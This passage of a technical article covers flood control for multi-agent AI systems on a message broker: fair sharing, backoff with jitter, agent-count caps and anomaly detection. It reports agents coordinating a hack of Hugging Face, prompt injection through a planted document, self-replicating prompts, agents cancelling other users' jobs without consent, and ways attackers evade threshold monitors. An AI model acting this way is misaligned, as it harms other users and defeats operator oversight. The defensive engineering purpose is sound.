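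Both methods can also miss a single task that keeps coming back. JetStream counts how many different messages it has sent again, not how many times it has sent each one. A task that was sent again a thousand times would count as one, and nats-lens needs at least two before it reports a short timer or repeated rejections. In a test with a consumer written in Go, the same messages kept returning, the count stayed flat, and nats-lens didn't report the short timer.

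To prevent repeats, Das recommends a timer that outlasts 99% of tasks, with progress signals for long tasks. But a long timer slows recovery. If an agent crashes under a five-minute timer, its task may wait five minutes for another agent. Progress signals avoid that delay but let a looping agent hold its task forever. The agent's runtime should therefore send the signals only until the deadline, then stop the agent and end delivery of the task. A cap on deliveries, perhaps three, also removes tasks that crash every agent that tries them.

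Some repeats will still occur, so agents need a way to recognise them. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, each agent keeps its own record of the steps it has accepted, but that record doesn't help if the broker sends the repeat to a different agent. *Agent Mesh* uses a ledger to suppress duplicate delegations, which can also catch these repeats if all of a tenant's agents share it. An agent that receives an expired task should acknowledge it or end its delivery, because rejecting it would make the broker send it again.

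## What can many agents do while each stays within its limit?

Many agents can together overload a tenant's consumers even if none of them exceeds its publish limit. One faulty update can cause this by changing how all the agents behave, without an attacker or any contact between the agents. Fair sharing protects normal agents as long as each flooding agent publishes more than a normal one does. It fails when a large number of agents flood the consumers while each publishes at a normal rate, or when a few messages each cause a lot of work.

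### Twenty-five agents at their limit

Suppose an update reaches half of one tenant's 50 agents on the example platform and makes them report every small step. These 25 agents publish at their limit of 20 messages a second each, while the other 25 still publish their normal 5. Together they publish 625 messages a second, which exceeds the tenant's cap of 500.

The gateway therefore has to reject 125 messages a second. If it treats all messages alike, every agent loses a fifth of its messages, including the 25 agents that never received the update.

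*Max-min fair sharing* takes the excess only from the agents that publish most. An allocation is max-min fair if no agent can get more without taking from another agent that has the same amount or less. The gateway can calculate it in three steps:

1. It divides the 500 messages equally, which gives each of the 50 agents 10.
2. The 25 normal agents need only 5 each, which leaves 125 unused.
3. It divides the remaining 375 among the 25 flooding agents, which get 15 each.

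| Messages per second | Tries to publish | Gets with proportional rejection | Gets with max-min fair sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each normal agent | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Each flooding agent | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| All 50 agents | 625 | 500 | 500 |

The normal agents now lose nothing at the gateway, but the consumers still receive 500 messages a second and can handle only 400. The lag reaches 24,000 messages after 240 seconds, and a tenant-wide breaker then stops all 50 agents.

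A separate breaker for each agent would have trouble identifying the flooding agents, because each sends only about 3% of its tenant's messages, compared with 92% for the single runaway agent in the earlier flood. The operator could set the breaker to stop any agent that publishes at more than twice its normal rate, but that would also stop healthy agents that are streaming long answers.

Every agent stayed within its limit of 20 messages a second, and the gateway held the tenant to its limit of 500. The backlog still grew because the tenant's limit is higher than the consumers' capacity. If the operator lowered that limit to 400, fair sharing would give each normal agent 5 messages a second and each flooding agent 11, and the backlog would stop growing. But the tenant could then no longer publish a short burst of real work above that rate and let the consumers catch up later.

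The operator could instead keep the cap at 500 and use fair queues between agents, as Amazon SQS does between tenants. The normal agents' 125 messages a second would go through with almost no delay, and only the flooding agents' messages would pile up. The breaker would then have to measure each agent's backlog separately, because the tenant's total would still pass 24,000.

If the update reached all 1,000 agents on the platform, they would publish 20,000 messages a second, the most the broker can take in. Caps of 500 messages a second per tenant would hold the 20 tenants to half of that, but oversold caps of 1,500 would let all 20,000 through.

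### Attack, infection or common cause

An attacker who controls many agents, perhaps through one planted document that they all read, can tell each of them to stay below its limit. Agents can also organise an attack among themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used a shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, counts about 1,200 agents on the board.

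An instruction can also spread from one agent to the next, as CORBA did in small groups. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) list self-replicating prompts among 193 threats. They drew up the list with a generative model and had an expert review it, so it shows that the threat is plausible but not how common it is. A flood of messages started this way would build up in stages, as each infected agent passes the instruction on.

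A common cause needs neither an attacker nor any contact between the agents. It may be a faulty update, a change to a model they all use, or an outage after which they all retry. Large cloud services have had several failures of this kind:

- **Google, June 2025:** A policy change triggered a fault in Service Control, a system that checks quotas, according to Google's report as quoted by Willison (2025). Another passage, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), admits that Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, which would have kept it from overloading other systems.
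- **Microsoft, February 2026:** After an earlier outage, a spike in traffic overwhelmed a service that gives programs their identities. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that many components then retried aggressively and that the retries quickly used up the capacity engineers added. According to Singal, Microsoft finally took all traffic off the service to repair it.
- **OpenAI, February 2026:** A routine deployment made some servers reject requests, and retries temporarily increased the traffic, according to OpenAI (2026). ChatGPT recovered within 20 minutes, when the deployment finished.
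- **Microsoft, May 2026:** A service began to recover at 12:40, but retries had overloaded it again by 14:40. Microsoft found the source of the retries and moved it to a separate cluster, and service was back to normal at 17:05.

These were cloud services, not message brokers, but a broker's clients can retry in the same way. The May outage also shows that operators can contain a flood with a common cause by isolating its source, if the source is easy to identify.

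### Do AI agents crowd together?

Agents that run on the same model and see the same information often make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with two simulated servers. Server A could complete six jobs a round and server B could complete two. Sixteen agents running GPT-6 Luna each had one job and could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round.

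When Ezaki and colleagues showed agents the request counts, all 16 agents in each of the 12 groups chose server A. The ten that it rejected all switched to server B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to server A. Without the counts, rejected agents mostly tried server A again, and the jobs finished sooner. Showing every agent the same load figures can therefore make crowding worse.

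In another test, nine agents learned that server A was working again after a failure. The two servers together could complete eight of the nine jobs. In four of the five models tested, nearly every agent that answered chose server A, so only about six jobs were completed. For two of these models, Ezaki and colleagues also told the agents that nine of them were competing, but this didn't solve the problem.

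They then gave the agents random numbers without explaining what the numbers were for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of eight.

| Model | No number | The same number for all nine | A different number for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

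Different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a reason to act differently, which helped GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini. The experiment was small and measured unused capacity, not a flood. But if a tenant's agents acted alike on a broker, they could all go to the same topic or resend their tasks at the same moment.

Crowding has also stopped real agents. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) ran 11 coding agents through one account with a model provider. Three crashed when their connections failed, after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers argue that all 11 would have finished if they had started 5 seconds apart.

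In simulations with ten or more agents, 72% to 100% failed without coordination, compared with at most 18% when their requests went through HiveMind, a proxy that schedules them. The gap is large partly because the simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from. Limiting the number of simultaneous requests was not enough, since 82% of the agents still failed in one test. The most useful part of HiveMind was automatic retrying with increasing delays.

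### Can agents share a limit by themselves?

Agents that know about each other could in principle agree on who publishes how much. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well agents with different users share a limited resource. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent that ran jobs overnight on a shared token budget. The budget was always too small. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens but only 100 million were available.

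The score was the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible result:

| Model | One agent for all users | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that can't talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Talking helped, but the separate agents still achieved less than half as much as a single agent that served everyone. Many of the separate agents did too little, so the results don't show that separate agents cause floods. As the teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Larger teams also tended to waste more of the budget on jobs they never finished.

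Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, but few tenants would accept a broker on which one user's agent can cancel another's work. An operator should therefore enforce the shares in the gateway rather than leave them to the agents.

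A shared limit with no such rule can affect its users unevenly. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each played a copy of the same video game, and three of them shared one account with a model provider. The account's rate limit slowed two of the three, and one of these took 2,050 turns, the fewest of all nine, compared with an average of about 3,700.

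### Random delays after an outage

Even a short outage can fill every agent's queue. If the example platform's broker is down for 20 seconds, each of the 1,000 agents will have 100 messages waiting, and each agent's token bucket allows a burst of exactly 100. When the broker returns, the agents can send 100,000 messages at once without breaking their own limits, which is five times what the broker can accept per second.

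If each agent instead waits a random time of up to 60 seconds, the old messages arrive at an average of 83 a second per tenant. Adding the normal 250 brings the total to 333 a second, which the tenant's consumers can handle. Spreading the old messages over 30 seconds would not be enough, because the total would be 417 a second.

In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) made 100 conversations switch at the same time from a failed model provider to a backup with a strict rate limit. Retries at fixed intervals kept the backup locked out indefinitely, while exponential backoff with random delays solved the problem. They work for a company that sells this kind of switching service, but the result agrees with long experience of ordinary programs.

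The random part of each delay has to be large enough. HiveMind calculates the delay before retry number k as

delay = min(maximum, base × 2ᵏ + random amount between 0 and base)

With a base of 1 second and k = 5, every agent waits between 32 and 33 seconds, so 1,000 agents that fail at the same moment all return within one second of each other. Once the delay reaches the maximum, the formula adds no randomness. Choosing a random delay between 0 and 32 seconds would spread the same retries out to about 31 a second.

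HiveMind also replaces its own delay with the provider's "Retry-After" time if the provider sends one. A gateway that gives 1,000 agents the same time could therefore make them all retry at once, so it should give each agent a different time.

A program should choose the delay, because language models are unreliable at random choices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to take part in a task, with a target of one third participating. When all four saw the same identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous, compared with 19% expected from independent choices. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced this only to 61%. When each agent received its own random number, it took part exactly when the number was below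 one third, in all 768 answers from the three models tested.

Random delays spread honest retries over time but don't reduce the total amount of work.

### Agents that create more agents

Fair sharing divides a tenant's message cap equally among its agents, so agents can gain a larger combined share by multiplying. Suppose the cap is 400 messages a second and the tenant has 50 agents, each publishing 5 messages a second. If an attacker adds 150 agents that publish at the same rate, fair sharing limits all 200 agents to 2 messages a second. The original agents lose 60% of their traffic even though no agent publishes unusually fast.

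A limit on the number of agents prevents this. With fair sharing, each agent is guaranteed at least the tenant's cap divided by the maximum number of agents. If the cap is 400 messages a second and the tenant may have at most 80 agents, each can always publish 400 ÷ 80 = 5 messages a second, even if an attacker controls the other 79. Agyemang and colleagues compare such a limit to an operating system's protection against a program that endlessly starts copies of itself.

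The operator also has to limit how quickly a program can replace its agents. If every new agent starts with a full bucket of 100 tokens, a program that creates and deletes ten agents a second can publish 1,000 messages a second, even though only a few agents exist at any time. Starting each new agent with an empty bucket prevents this.

For *sub-agents*, the platform could adopt a rule from Sharma and Shah, whose proposed architecture never lets an agent pass on more authority than it has. Applied to publishing, the rule would make an agent share its limit with every sub-agent it starts. An agent and its nine sub-agents would then share 20 messages a second, whereas separate limits would allow them 200. Sharma and Shah give no measurements of their design. The rule could be too strict for useful parallel work, since ten agents at the normal rate need 50 messages a second. The platform could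 grant a particular job a higher limit, as long as the agents can't grant it themselves.

All of this requires the platform to track which agent started which, so only the platform should be able to start agents and issue their credentials.

### A few very costly messages

A few messages can overload a tenant if each causes a lot of work. The example tenant's 50 agents can complete at most 50 model calls a second. Suppose 25 of them each publish one extra task every 10 seconds, and each task needs 20 calls. The tenant's traffic rises by only 2.5 messages a second, or 1%, but the extra tasks need 50 calls a second, the tenant's entire capacity.

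To prevent this, the gateway can also limit the work that each agent's messages cause. For example, the tasks an agent publishes could together use at most one model call a second. The 25 flooding agents could then cause at most 25 calls a second, leaving half the capacity for the others.

The gateway usually doesn't know in advance how many calls a task will need, but it can reserve the maximum, as the gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* does with tokens. It must also count the calls against the right agent. HiveMind gives each agent a token budget, warns it at 85% and stops it at 100%, but it counts tokens against the agent that makes the model calls. In this flood, that would stop the reviewers but not the agents that sent them the work.

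Charging for each call is less effective than a fixed budget. It gives the customer a reason to fix a faulty agent, but an attacker who has hijacked the agent spends the customer's money.

### Essential work first

When consumers have more work than they can handle, the platform can at least run the most important tasks first. HiveMind sorts requests into four priority levels and, within each level, starts with those expected to use the fewest tokens. Starting with small requests also helps against messages that take a lot of processing, although a steady supply of small requests could delay a large one forever.

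An explicit order of priority helped in another part of *Worse Together*. Four agents each had to get a correction into a shared program before a deadline, but there weren't enough test machines for all of them. Teams of separate agents achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while a single agent achieved 92% and 93%. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent that dropped the least important correction, both teams reached 97%.

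These agents followed the order honestly. On a broker, the gateway should assign the priority, based on the kind of task and who requested it. Like the topic reserved for urgent messages, the highest level needs its own limit. If it were limited to 100 of the 400 messages a second that the consumers handle, a flood of supposedly essential messages would still leave 300 for everything else.

### Looking at all agents together

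A change too small to notice in one agent can be obvious in a tenant's total traffic. Suppose each of a tenant's 50 agents raises its rate from 5 to 6 messages a second. Over 30 seconds, one agent publishes 180 messages instead of 150. If messages arrive independently, the standard deviation is about 12 messages, so the increase is about 2.4 standard deviations. With 1,000 agents on the platform, chance alone would produce several increases of that size in every 30-second period.

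The tenant publishes 9,000 messages in total instead of 7,500. The total normally varies by only about 87, so this increase of 1,500 is about 17 times the normal variation. Real agents publish in bursts and react to the same events, so their total varies more, but looking at many agents together still helps.

Liang's SECUREVENT uses totals like these. For each five-second window, the prototype calculated nine measures, including the publishing rate, the fan-out and how much the set of senders changed. It learned what was normal from 500 harmless windows, then looked for large deviations. The six simulated attacks included a flood and a case of collusion.

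The statistical model alone caught every attack window but raised a false alarm in 1.21% of the harmless ones. A day has 17,280 five-second windows, so that rate would mean about 209 false alarms a day. The model combined with fixed rules raised no false alarms but missed 3% of the attack windows.

The lack of false alarms also offers limited reassurance, because the 3,600 windows cover only five hours. Even if every window had been harmless, a system that raised 14 false alarms a day could by chance have raised none during the test. The overall result combines all six attacks, so it doesn't show how well the system detected collusion.

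The traffic was artificial, so Liang does not present the results as a benchmark. They show only that the system can find attacks that change the nine figures. Liang also doesn't describe any surges in the harmless traffic, such as those caused by a product launch or a restart after an outage. Such surges are the harmless traffic that an operator would most easily mistake for a coordinated flood.

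An attacker who knows about the monitoring can adapt to it. Liang warns that attackers may keep each figure just below its threshold, or raise their traffic so slowly that the system learns to treat it as normal.

### When the flood looks like honest work

Suppose an attacker makes 25 of the tenant's agents publish 10 plausible review requests a second each. On the same day, a product launch makes the other 25 agents publish 10 real ones a second each. The total is 500 messages a second, but the consumers can handle only 400. Fair sharing gives every agent 8 a second, so honest and hijacked agents both lose a fifth of their messages. Detection across agents shows that traffic has doubled but doesn't identify the real requests. A breaker for each agent would treat all 50 alike, because they all publish plausible requests at the same rate.

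Charging for work doesn't separate the two groups either, because a fake review takes as many model calls as a real one. Prioritising essential requests helps only if the attacker can't produce them. Random delays don't help, because neither group is retrying.

The limits that still work don't depend on telling honest and hostile messages apart. The tenant's cap protects the other 19 tenants, and a maximum number of agents keeps the attacker from reducing everyone's share further. Within the tenant, someone has to find out where the tasks came from. If the platform records which person or scheduled job started each chain of messages, the operator may find that all the suspicious reviews trace back to one document or account, and can block that source. If the attacker submitted them through many ordinary customer accounts, the records will look normal too, and the tenant will have to add consumers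 or decide which work to leave undone.
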